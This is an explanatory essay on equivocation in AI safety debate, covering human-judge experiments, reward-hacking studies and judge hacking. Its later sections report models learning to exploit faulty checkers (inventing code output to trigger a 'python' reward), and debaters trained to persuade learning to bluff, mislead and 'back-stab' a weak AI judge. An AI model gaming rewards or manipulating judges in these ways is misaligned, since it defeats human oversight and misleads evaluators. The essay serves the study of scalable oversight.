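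The accusation is harder to judge when it is made against a group. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey*, a post from the rationalist community around the website LessWrong, describes a hypothetical movement in which some members consistently defend a sensible claim, some consistently defend a crazy one, and others make the crazy claim but retreat to the sensible one under pressure. When someone from the sensible camp quotes what her friends have written, a critic can reply that this is just the motte. She can't disprove this, because any further quotations would look like the motte too.

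The post concedes that a group may deliberately divide the claims among its members. The youth organisations of Finnish political parties often make more radical claims than the parties themselves, and outsiders cannot tell how much of this is planned. Commenters on the post proposed accusing only individuals who shift between claims, and *Mob and Bailey*, a later post on LessWrong, recommends talking to specific people. By this standard, Shackel's case against Fish is incomplete. Fish was reporting what sociologists of science say, so Shackel would have to show that Fish himself had relied on the bolder claim before retreating from it. Limiting the accusation to individuals does little harm in a debate before a judge, because the transcript shows which debater said what.

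A critic can also use the accusation to dismiss a fair clarification. Harris's *Commentary on Shackel* (2003) responds to a conference paper on two of Shackel's rhetorical manoeuvres. In a passage quoted in an online discussion, *The motte and bailey fallacy* (2023), Harris writes that Shackel is "just as guilty of avoiding a true fight" as the postmodernists, because he keeps retreating to his siege engine. A critic who insists that an opponent must really hold the bold claim avoids answering the one the opponent defends.

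In *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to popularise Shackel's term, describes how these accusations can reach a deadlock. He considers the motte-and-bailey the mirror image of "weak-manning", which is attacking the silliest people on the other side. On a topic as broad as religion or feminism, each side can accuse the other and find examples to support the accusation. Alexander advises people to drop broad labels and argue about a specific proposition, because a change of subject should then be obvious. Granting the safe claim also helps, because if the speaker wants nothing more, there may never have been a bolder claim.

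### Following the conclusions

The conclusions a speaker draws from a claim are a better guide to whether a change is honest revision than the retreat itself. The listener can note which conclusions the speaker drew from the strong reading, then substitute the weak reading, as Shackel did with Foucault's "truth", and check which conclusions still follow. The speaker can keep any that still follow, but has to find new support for the rest or drop them.

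Honest revision means withdrawing the strong claim and everything that rested on it. A speaker commits the fallacy by keeping a conclusion that only the strong claim supports, or by denying having made the claim after relying on it. A speaker can do either without intending to deceive. A commenter on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* admits to making such switches by accident in private thought and barely noticing them. Walton asks whether a commitment in dialogue is a state of mind or something that others infer from what a person says and does. Telling the fallacy from honest revision requires only commitments of the second kind.

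Suppose an engineer tells a town council that a closed bridge is safe and recommends opening it to cars and lorries. A councillor asks how she tested it, and she says she drove several cars across and measured no unusual movement. "Safe" could mean safe for cars, which her test supports, or safe for all traffic, which it doesn't. The conversation could continue in three ways.

In the first, the engineer says, "I shouldn't have called it safe without qualification. Open it to cars, but keep lorries off until we've tested it with a heavier load." This is honest revision because she withdraws the strong claim and the advice about lorries, and keeps only the advice about cars, which the weak claim supports. If she returns a month later with the results of a lorry test and again recommends opening the bridge to lorries, she now has evidence for her old position. The 2018 debate rules would treat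 her admission as a defeat, though argumentation theorists have written formal rules that allow speakers to withdraw claims.

In the second conversation, the engineer says, "By 'safe' I mean that it carried the test traffic without any trouble," and the councillor accepts this. The council then turns to the cost of a diversion for lorries. "We don't need one," says the engineer. "We've just agreed that the bridge is safe." She has kept a conclusion that depends on the strong reading of "safe", as the car seller did. The councillor can expose the switch by substituting the engineer's definition into her argument, which becomes "The bridge carried several cars without any trouble, so lorries don't need a diversion."

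In the third, the councillor objects that driving cars across a bridge does not show that it can carry lorries. The engineer replies, "I never said it could." She did not use those words, but she recommended opening the bridge to lorries, and only the strong reading of "safe" supported that recommendation. Even if she now drops it, her denial is unfair because it makes the councillor appear to have attacked something nobody said. A debate judge might hold that against the honest side. If she had recommended opening the bridge only to cars, the same reply would be a fair correction, and the councillor would be wrong to dismiss it as a motte.

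When the first two engineers retreat, they say nearly the same thing, because both now claim only what the test showed. To tell them apart, the councillor has to remember the original recommendation and notice what happens to it later, possibly under another agenda item.

People can also disagree about what evidence a conclusion requires. The engineer might argue that the car test is enough to clear the bridge for lorries, because the bridge was built to carry trains and any serious weakness would have shown up under a car. This would be a legitimate defence of the strong claim. The council would then have to decide whether the argument is correct, which depends on facts about bridges rather than on the meaning of "safe".

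## Why a human judge may miss the switch

To catch the switch, the councillor has to remember how the engineer explained "safe", notice that the word now means safe for lorries, and see that the advice about the diversion depends on this new meaning. A judge with an independent 80% chance of managing each step would catch only about half of all switches (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

A debate judge can reread the transcript but has little reason to return to a passage they have already accepted unless something makes them suspicious. The closest experiments studied other lapses of attention and other kinds of rhetoric, so we can only infer from them how judges would respond to equivocation.

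### Reading past a wrong word

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. The psychologists Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this effect, called the Moses illusion, in experiments described in a later study, *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*. They warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer, but across four questions with a wrong name, participants still answered as if the name were correct 52.3% of the time, despite knowing the right one.

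In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson moved the name to the front of a statement, "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether it was true or false. The error rate fell to 26.5%. They changed both the position of the name and the form of the answer, so it is unclear which change helped.

*Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* attributes the illusion to a shortcut in which readers settle for a "good enough" interpretation of a sentence and answer that, instead of working out its full meaning. The same shortcut explains why "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine. The sentence starts by comparing numbers of people and ends by comparing numbers of trips, and people who accept it are often surprised at how hard it is to say what it means.

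A car buyer who reads this way may remember that the seller has checked the car but forget what the check involved. When the seller later says "since I've checked it", the words match what the buyer remembers. This is probably harder to catch than the Moses question, where one word is wrong and the reader can compare it with something he has known for years. In an equivocation the word is right both times, so the judge has to compare its meaning with something he read a few minutes ago.

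However, an honest debater can point out the ambiguous word, whereas nobody in the Moses experiments pointed out the wrong name. The lower error rate in the second experiment is some evidence that drawing attention to a word helps. But people still missed the wrong name about a quarter of the time when it was the first word they read, which is a reason to expect that judges will sometimes miss the switch even when it is pointed out.

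### A debate about a missing necklace

The part of the judge's task that Liu and colleagues came closest to testing is noticing that a conclusion rests on a bad step. They built debates from four short detective stories with known solutions. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. The thief is Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet, but suspicion also falls on Colonel Barrow, who came in a baggy suit with large pockets. One AI debater accused Fiona and the other accused the colonel. Each spoke three times, first setting out facts from the story, then making its case, then replying to the other side.

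Each story had one plain debate and sixteen manipulated ones, for a total of 68. To manipulate a debate, the researchers had an AI model rewrite one side's case and reply in one of four ways. The new version kept returning to the facts the side had opened with (anchoring), ran much longer than it needed to (verbosity), used technical or legal-sounding language (jargon), or relied on a fallacy. The seven fallacies included the straw man, the false dilemma and begging the question, but not equivocation. Half of the manipulations helped the side accusing the real culprit and half helped the side accusing an innocent suspect, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric from that of the truth.

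After exclusions, 369 people recruited online took part. Each judged a single debate, with a 50-cent bonus for naming the real culprit. The manipulations moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The four kinds looked similar, but none had a statistically significant effect of its own:

| Manipulation | Shift towards manipulated side (points) | 95% interval | Judges who picked out the manipulated side | Judges who also named the manipulation |
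|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Fallacy | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 23.7% | 7.9% |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 28.0% | 8.0% |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 34.7% | 20.8% |

The interval for fallacies includes both no effect and a large one. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that rhetoric can sway debate judges, but it is weak evidence about fallacies in particular.

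Liu and colleagues also selected which manipulated debates to use. They showed each one to six AI models, kept it only if it moved at least one model towards the manipulated side and none away from it, and regenerated the rest. The 8.6 points therefore describe rhetoric that had already worked on at least one AI judge. This selection is not unrealistic, since a debater in training would also keep what works, but the average fallacy or piece of jargon may have less effect.

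A more serious limit for debate is that the opponent never replied to the manipulation. The researchers rewrote only one side's speeches and left the other side's as they were in the plain debate, so if a debater committed a straw man, its opponent did not object. The experiment therefore shows how judges respond when nobody points out the trick, but the case for debate depends on the opponent pointing it out.

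The overall gain of 8.6 points also averages a large gain for the side that spoke second and a small loss for the side that spoke first. The second speaker won 29.2% of the plain debates and 50.3% of those in which it used a manipulation, a gain of 21.1 points. The first speaker won 70.8% of the plain debates and 66.9% of those in which it used one, a loss of 3.9 points. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the loss may well be due to chance, but there is no evidence in these figures that manipulation helped the first speaker.

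Judges were right only about half the time, with or without a manipulation, which is no better than guessing between two suspects. People with so little basis for a decision may be easier to sway than judges who can partly work out the answer themselves. Liu and colleagues also report that judges did much better when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% right, against 41%). But each story kept the same speaking order throughout, and that side spoke first in the two stories that judges found easiest, so the difference may come from the stories rather than the speaking order.

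### What the judges noticed

After the verdict, the researchers asked the judges whether either side had argued in a biased way. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55.2% said yes, compared with 48.6% of those who had read an unmanipulated one. Only 30% of the first group picked out the manipulative side, and 11% named the kind of manipulation. Judges who said they were familiar with that kind were no less likely to side with the debater who used it.

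Judges who picked out the manipulated side had chosen it less often than the other judges (48% against 63%). Spotting a trick may protect people from it, but the question came after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Judges who picked out the manipulated side were about as likely as the others to have named the real culprit (52% against 51%). Half of the manipulations supported the right answer, so a judge who distrusts a manipulative speaker will sometimes distrust the one who is right.

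Explanations written by 242 judges suggest that people may also miss switches because most of them think about the crime and not the arguments. Liu and colleagues classed 155 of the judges as simply trying to work out who did it, and 46 as looking for clues that were not in the story. Another 28 considered both the case and the arguments, and 13 considered only the arguments. Only 21 mentioned a flaw in someone's reasoning. One judge of the necklace debate wrote that the colonel's accuser made "a more persuasive argument because it highlights the colonel's baggy suit with large pockets", and preferred this clue to the dents in the carpet.

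Judging which story is more plausible is a sensible way to solve a mystery, but it would do little to expose an equivocation. Someone deciding whether pockets or dents are the better clue has no reason to check whether a word has changed meaning.

Nine judges based their verdict on a contradiction in the story or in someone's testimony, and all nine were right. Eight of them had read manipulated debates, and only two of the eight chose the manipulated side, compared with 63% of the other judges who gave reasons. The numbers are tiny, and all nine had the easiest story. Even if looking for contradictions protects judges from other tricks, it may not protect them from equivocation, because the two sentences involved appear to agree.

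### Errors that training can find

For training, a judge's error rate matters less than whether a debater can cause the errors. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and nothing the debaters do affects which ones the judge gets wrong. A right answer earns 0.8 points on average and a wrong one 0.2. A debater can raise its average only by being right more often, so the judge's mistakes slow training but don't push it toward wrong answers.

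Suppose another judge is always right, except that he accepts a wrong answer whenever its defender switches the sense of a word. If 1% of the defences of wrong answers contain such a switch before training, he accepts only 1% of wrong answers and looks far more reliable than the first judge. But if the debater learns to switch every time, his error rate on wrong answers rises to 100%, even though he judges exactly as he did before.

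Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, give a formula for the random case. The difference in average reward between right and wrong answers is

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

For the first judge, J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. Theory predicts that a model learns more slowly as J shrinks, learns nothing when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative. The formula assumes the error rates stay fixed, but the second judge's J starts at 0.99 and falls to zero as the debater learns the trick.

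Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the contrast with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these exactly, so the researchers could add errors to the checker deliberately. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly affected the final result. The researchers then made the checker accept any answer containing the word "python", right or wrong. The model learned to write code and invent the code's output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

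When the magic word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model put the word at the start and usually then did the arithmetic properly. Both words earned the same reward, but only "python" led the model to replace its arithmetic with something useless. Equivocation would be more like "python", because a debater uses it in place of a sound argument.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from the wider literature that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. In one study they cover, a model trained on mathematics with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions scored 72% on a standard test, about four points below the same model trained with correct rewards. But another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

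A model does not always learn to exploit errors in its reward. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the damage depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much more reward it earned with the trigger than without it. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Similarly, if judges caught half of all equivocations, a debater that could also win honestly might never learn to equivocate. But a debater defending a wrong answer cannot win honestly, so equivocating may be its best option even if it works only half the time. Its opponent is also learning, and may get better at exposing switches. The experiments had no opponent and no human judge, so they do not show which of these effects would be stronger.

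In the 2018 proposal, a model learns to predict the judge's verdicts and stands in for him, so it could also learn his blind spots. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that neural networks can often tolerate much random error, but that a reward model, which learns to predict people's ratings, will probably absorb any error that raters make consistently. If people regularly missed switches in the training debates, the predictor would learn to reward those switches too.

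Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about AI-written research in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. Training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. In debate, such training would remove the equivocations that sound like puns, such as the one on "bank", and leave those on words like "displacement".

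### Asking more judges, or asking other questions

Random errors largely cancel out if enough people judge the same debate. If each of eleven jurors independently has a 30% chance of missing a particular switch, a majority will miss it only about 8% of the time. But if the switch is subtle enough that each has a 60% chance of missing it, a majority will miss it about 75% of the time, and the jury does worse than one person.

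Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), argues in his Cambridge talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that debaters can steer a dispute towards whatever the judge is bad at. *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), which he wrote with Witte and Akata, calls for solutions to this problem. In the talk, he proposes juries as a partial remedy. Juries help when jurors make different mistakes, but they can amplify mistakes that jurors share. People probably share many of their mistakes about equivocation, because they speak the same language and find the same meanings easy to confuse. Jurors who know the subject might still notice a switch that others miss.

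If a judge always gets a certain kind of question wrong, repeating the question will not help, so the debate has to reach its answer through other questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from UK AISI, sketches a way to enforce this. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob first picks a small fraction of all possible questions, say 1%. Whenever the judge answers one of these, Bob may change the answer to anything he likes. If Alice wins against the best possible Bob, her argument would hold even if the judge were wrong about any 1% of questions.

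A judge's error rate depends on which questions are counted. A judge might be wrong about only 1% of everyday questions, but trained debaters could steer almost every dispute into that 1%. For example, sentences that rely on two close senses of a word may be rare among everyday questions but still appear in every round against a dishonest debater. Researchers could instead count only the questions that trained debaters ask. They can observe these questions, but they would still have to assume that the judge gets 99% of them right.

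A commenter on the post objected that everything relevant to one dispute may amount to far less than 1% of all possible questions, in which case Bob can overwrite every answer that matters and Alice loses even when she is right. Another asked how anyone could measure the judge's error rate on questions whose answers nobody knows. One reply suggested raising the percentage until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lowering it slightly. That would set the percentage near the highest level that still allows useful work, which may be too low to protect against the judge's errors.

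## What debate experiments with human judges have found

Barnes and colleagues came across shifting claims in 2019 while looking for rules that would let a non-expert reliably judge a debate between experts. Later researchers measured how often judges reach the right answer, and most of their results favour debate. But these researchers were not studying equivocation, and some of their rules made it harder for debaters to equivocate successfully.

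### OpenAI's physics puzzles

The OpenAI team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one.

At first the debaters took turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare their accuracy with two baselines. The first was judges' accuracy before they had seen anything. The second, which was harder to beat, was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might support either answer.

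The team dropped this plan, partly because the workers rushed the task. It then found better judges and let them talk to the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

Dishonest debaters often ignored questions. In one exchange, the dishonest debater stalled by pretending not to understand a question, and asked a new one to gain control of the discussion. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections each side had answered. In many debates, the two debaters ended up repeating slightly different versions of their best argument, which makes it hard to hold either of them to a particular version.

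A dishonest debater could also win by being the first to break the problem into parts. If the breakdown was wrong, every later claim could be true and the answer still false. The honest debater then had to spend its turns attacking that breakdown, which seemed to work less well than presenting its own.

The team tried to stop the evasions with stricter formats in which debaters argued about one specific claim at a time. These formats exposed the problem of ambiguity, as in the argument about the iceberg.

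By then the team had replaced its statistical comparisons with a target of judges identifying the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. The team wanted rules that gave honesty an obvious advantage, and with a high target it could quickly see when a set of rules fell short.

The team described what went wrong but not how often, and it tested most of its rules internally instead of on outside judges. It also deliberately looked for failures, using the hardest questions and most devious strategies it could think of. Its reports therefore can't be used to estimate how common successful equivocation is, but they do show that intelligent people with plenty of time sometimes fail to pin a claim down.

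### Debates about stories

Several later groups used questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Only the debaters know the text, so the judge has to depend on them, much as a person might depend on an AI system that knows more.

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one convincing argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading the two arguments did not help judges choose between the answers. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments. Judges did about as well without any arguments as with them.

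These debates were too short to contain a full motte-and-bailey, because they ended with the challenge, before a debater could retreat to a more defensible claim and later return to the original one. A debater could still have used one word in two senses within a single argument, but nobody would have had the chance to ask what the word meant.

Michael and colleagues suggest other reasons for the poor results. The judges in those experiments could skim the text for 90 seconds, and may have learned more from that than from the arguments. They also could not question the debaters. In Michael and colleagues' own experiment, run at New York University in 2023, the judge could ask questions and saw only the passages the debaters quoted. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software checked and highlighted the quotations, so the judge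 knew they came from the story.

The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on the university's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges scored points for the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Debaters scored points for the probability the judge gave to the answer they were defending, so a dishonest debater had an incentive to use any tactic that might persuade the judge.

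Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Some questions had faulty answer keys, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even perfect judging would have scored about 92.5%. Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, there was no detectable difference in judges' accuracy between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, which made its consultancies easier to judge.

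### Why the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues read through the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. A session could have several.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Share of misjudged debates | Share of misjudged consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side did not use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
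| Dishonest side played to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Question hinged on slight differences in meaning | 8% | 0% |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

The row about differences in meaning, at 8% or about two debates, comes closest to equivocation. But the label describes the question, not the debater's conduct, and two people can disagree about a fine distinction without either changing what a word means. None of the labels covers a debater who changes a claim. The table also leaves out any shift in meaning or claim that a judge caught, because Michael and colleagues labelled only the sessions that judges got wrong.

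The second row matters for equivocation because an opponent can expose a switch in meaning only if the judge takes in the explanation. In more than a third of the misjudged debates, the judge overlooked an argument that the researchers considered clear. An explanation of how a word's meaning has changed is probably harder to follow than most.

The last row is about evasion. A dishonest consultant could leave out whatever hurt its case. One piece of advice from the group's feedback sessions was to deny that the story contained any evidence for the other answer. In a debate, the opponent could quote that evidence.

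Judges also came to punish exposed lies heavily without being told to. In one debate, the debater with the right answer lied about the story, the opponent exposed the lie, and the judge chose the wrong answer. Punishing lies does not deter a debater who equivocates without saying anything false.

### A consultant who changed what "primary" meant

One of the consultancies that Michael and colleagues published in full contains an attempt to shift a claim. The story, *Muck Man*, is about "changelings", people whose bodies have been altered to suit other planets. The question was what the primary benefit of becoming one is. The correct answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences, but the consultant had to argue for superhuman powers.

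The consultant began with the main character, Asa, who wants powers to take revenge on the company that framed him. It then claimed that changelings in general can develop powers according to their environment. The judge asked whether becoming a changeling makes people more adaptable or is simply how they adapt to a particular planet. The consultant chose the second. The judge's question pinned the claim down by replacing a suggestion of open-ended powers with one alteration for a particular planet.

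In its last speech, the consultant argued that labour is always a secondary benefit because changelings gain their powers before they become useful as workers. The consultant had used "primary" to mean "most important to Asa" and now also used it to mean "first in time", but the question asked about neither. The judge replied that the argument was "devolving into semantics" and that Asa's personal motives were beside the point.

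However, the judge had already given the correct answer a probability of 90% before that speech, persuaded by the text of the story. The consultant had quoted a line about the advantages of changeling bodies but stopped before the next sentence, which says that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling. The judge kept asking for the missing words, and as the consultant supplied them, the judge's probability for the correct answer rose from 35% to 60% and then to 90%.

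The judge noticed the shift, but relied mostly on verified quotations to do so. It also took nine speeches from the consultant, more than twice the average, and Michael and colleagues call the outcome atypical. A judge in a physics debate can't find out what "displacement" means by asking for the missing half of a quotation.

### Stronger debaters and stronger beliefs

In a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael described a similar test with AI debaters, which Khan, Hughes and colleagues published that year as *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Debate again worked better than consultancy with human judges, who were not overconfident. The researchers also varied how good the debaters were at winning. Judges became more accurate as the debaters improved, but less accurate as consultants improved. Michael said the consultancy trend is hard to interpret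 because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

The first trend is some evidence against the idea that better debaters mostly find better tricks. If equivocation had been an easy way to win, the stronger dishonest debaters might have found it, and accuracy might have fallen. But the honest debaters were also improving, and both sides could quote the texts they were debating. In the same talk, Michael reported that a DeepMind team had not got positive results when it tested debate on questions with no text to quote and with weaker AI models as judges. That fits the suspicion that quotation matters a great deal, although the result may have been due to the AI judges.

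*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) studied judges who, unlike those judging debates about a fictional story, already had opinions on the subject. The claims concerned COVID-19 and climate change. According to Carro and colleagues, the study divided judges into those with mainstream views and those with sceptical ones, and compared people with AI models. People gained from debate, though less than in Carro and colleagues' own experiment. A debater could equivocate on claims like these. For example, a vaccine can be "effective" because it prevents infection or because it prevents serious illness, and a debater might defend one meaning and draw conclusions from the other. But every claim had to be checkable against reliable sources, so the experimenters had to avoid questions whose answer depended on which meaning was used.

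Carro and colleagues chose ten less familiar topics, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of claims about each, with one true and one false claim in each pair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each debater made three statements of up to 100 words, and both wrote at the same time. Judges said which claim they believed, read the exchange, and answered again.

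The experiments collected 507 human judgments, but the main result comes from 92 people who each read one debate and answered the question it was about. The share who answered correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Among the 80 people in consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

In the debate group, 19 of the 54 people who were wrong at first changed to the right answer, while 4 of the 38 who were right changed to the wrong one. This is evidence against the possibility that reading a debate only made people guess again, which could also have raised accuracy because the group started below 50%. Random guessing would have changed right and wrong answers at about the same rate. In consultancy, 16 people moved towards the truth and 18 away from it, as one would expect if people tend to follow a consultant who is wrong half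 the time.

After reading, the debate group was about nine percentage points more accurate than the consultancy group, but chance could easily produce a gap that size with so few people. The evidence for debate comes mainly from the change within the debate group. Even in that group, 39 of the 92 judges ended up believing the false statement.

### What "functionally" leaves open

Carro and colleagues required their debaters to argue from one general position throughout, partly to stop them from exploiting linguistic ambiguity. Under this rule, a debater who equivocates cannot retreat to a claim that the other side accepts.

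It doesn't fix the meaning of individual words. In a debate about American aviation policy, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that it had only funded research and concluded that such flights were not viable. The dishonest debater had to argue as though no aircraft could reliably fly faster than sound, and its opponent brought up Concorde, which carried passengers at supersonic speed.

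In its opening statement, the dishonest debater said that nobody can ban something that "doesn't functionally exist". This could mean that no supersonic airliner worked, which is false but would leave nothing to ban. It could also make the weaker claim that none was a practical business, which is easier to defend but leaves Concorde for the government to ban. The debater could have switched between these meanings without leaving its assigned position, but Carro and colleagues print only the first round, so the example doesn't show whether it did.

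### Three judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge better than individuals. They sorted 216 judges from three of their completed experiments into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then counted the votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant (p = .028).

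Most of the advantage over single judges could come from averaging out independent mistakes. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, about 59% of individual judges were right after the debate. If three such judges erred independently, their majority would be right about 63% of the time, which is very close to the observed figure.

Voting did not help when most judges in a group shared a mistake. In half of the groups, most members began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that no supersonic aircraft exists. After the debate, 41.7% of these groups voted for the right answer, while individuals with a false general belief were right about 44% of the time in the same experiments. The difference is tiny and may be due to chance, but its direction fits what one would expect when a majority shares an error. An equivocation that fools most people would likewise give groups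 a mistaken majority.

In another experiment, small groups discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes before giving their final answers, so a judge who spotted a switch could point it out to the others. Accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after), but confidence rose from 66 to 71. When two AI models took the place of the other people in the discussion, human judges' accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could also be due to chance. None of the debaters were told to equivocate, so there may have been few switches to point out.

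### How much room the rules left for shifting

The experiments differ most in how easily a debater could have changed a claim and how easily someone could have caught it.

| Experiment | Fixed by the experimenters | Text the judge could check | Length | Could the judge ask questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, free-text debates | Each side's answer | None | Open-ended, 350 characters per statement | Only in later versions |
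| Parrish and colleagues | Each side's answer | The whole text, for 90 seconds | One or two turns each | No |
| Michael and colleagues | Each side's answer | Verified quotations | Until the judge stopped, 750 characters per turn | Yes |
| Carro and colleagues | Each side's answer and general position | None | Three turns each, 100 words per turn | Only in consultancy |

Assigning answers to debaters prevents the crudest kind of shift, in which a debater abandons its answer for another. It doesn't prevent shifts in the intermediate claims, where the X1/X2 pattern occurs. It also makes the dishonest debater's task harder than it might be in training, because a system that could choose its own answer might choose an ambiguous one and defend whichever reading the judge preferred.

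Short exchanges give a debater fewer chances to retreat to a weaker claim and later return to the stronger one, but they also leave the opponent less room to explain the shift. In Carro and colleagues' format, a debater could make a claim in the first round, face an objection in the second and reinterpret the claim in the third. The opponent could not respond to the reinterpretation because both sides wrote their last statements at the same time.

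Asking questions seems to protect judges, as it did against the consultant in *Muck Man*. Before their main experiment, Michael and colleagues tried debates in which the judge stayed silent. Debaters were sometimes unsure whether they had answered a point and could end up arguing it again, and judges were left with basic confusions that nobody cleared up. Questions were not enough in the OpenAI debates, though, where able judges could also interact with the debaters. The two settings differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that the New York judges could check an answer against the words of a story.

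### What an average can hide

The 84% accuracy in Michael and colleagues' debates is some evidence that equivocation is not a reliable way to win arguments about short stories. Experienced debaters, free to choose their tactics and scored on persuading the judge, defended wrong answers for months and won only about one debate in six. If switching the sense of a word had worked reliably, some of them would probably have noticed. The advice that Michael and colleagues published from their feedback sessions, which dealt mostly with consultancy and AI debaters, mentions denying evidence and appearing cooperative, but not changing what a word means.

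Michael and colleagues caution that a dishonest strategy might exist that would defeat debate, and that their debaters either did not find it or gave up too early. Carro and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, which show average performance on fixed statements, not the worst a debater could do if it could choose its claims.

Judges can also be right in most debates even if a rare trick always fools them. In the debates at New York University, judges were right in about 130 of 154, or 84%. If dishonest debaters had equivocated in eight of those debates and won all eight, judges would have been right in 130 of the other 146, or 89%. But the overall figure could also be 84% if dishonest debaters had equivocated in most debates and judges had nearly always caught them. That second case would be reassuring, while the first would be alarming if training then taught an AI debater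 to equivocate every time.

Someone could begin to tell them apart by reading the transcripts, including those of debates that judges got right, and counting the switches. Michael and colleagues have released their data. They also asked participants to rate how much each debater argued about semantics instead of facts, and a reader could start with those ratings.

Researchers could learn more by giving dishonest debaters an argument that depends on an ambiguous claim, running matching debates with exact wording, and leaving the honest debater free to reply. Liu and colleagues did not allow such replies when they tested other fallacies. If the ambiguity lowered judges' accuracy from 84% to 74%, researchers would need roughly 250 debates of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. That is more than the New York group managed in seven months with human debaters. It should be feasible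 with AI debaters, since Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people online for their experiments.

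## What models learn when they are trained to persuade

The experiments with human judges did not train the AI debaters on the verdicts they received. A debater rewarded for winning might discover tactics that no prompt suggested, perhaps including shifting its claims. Several experiments since 2024 have rewarded models for convincing a judge or pleasing an evaluator. The models learned to contradict themselves, bluff, quibble over wording and make true but misleading statements. None of these experiments measured how often a model used one word in two senses.

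### A critic that agreed first and attacked last

Wells and colleagues (2026) observed the clearest example of a shifting claim. They trained one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, to play two roles: a proposer that solved a competition mathematics problem and a critic that argued the solution was wrong. In the longer of their two formats, the proposer then answered the critic, and the critic had the last word. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, which stayed fixed during training, judged whether the solution was correct. Training rewarded the proposer when the judge accepted the solution and the critic when the judge rejected it.

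In the longer format, the critic learned a tactic that Wells and colleagues call a back-stab. It first said the solution appeared correct, then used its last turn to denounce it in harsh, emotive language. After about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts matched the truth far less often, mainly because the judge was rejecting more and more correct solutions. The decline was slower and milder when the judge was the same model as the debaters.

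The critic openly reversed its position without changing the meaning of any word. The judge could see both statements and could have asked what had changed, so the result shows how weak a small AI judge can be, rather than that ambiguity is hard to detect. It also shows that a model can learn to change its position for effect without being told to, even when the debaters' prompts include a note about seeking the truth.

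Wells and colleagues blame the rules, under which the critic gained nothing by being honest and spoke last. Speaking last may also explain why the critic benefited from agreeing at first. When it agrees, the proposer has nothing to rebut, and by the time it attacks, the proposer can no longer reply. In the X1/X2 pattern, by contrast, a debater waits to see the challenge before it settles what it meant.

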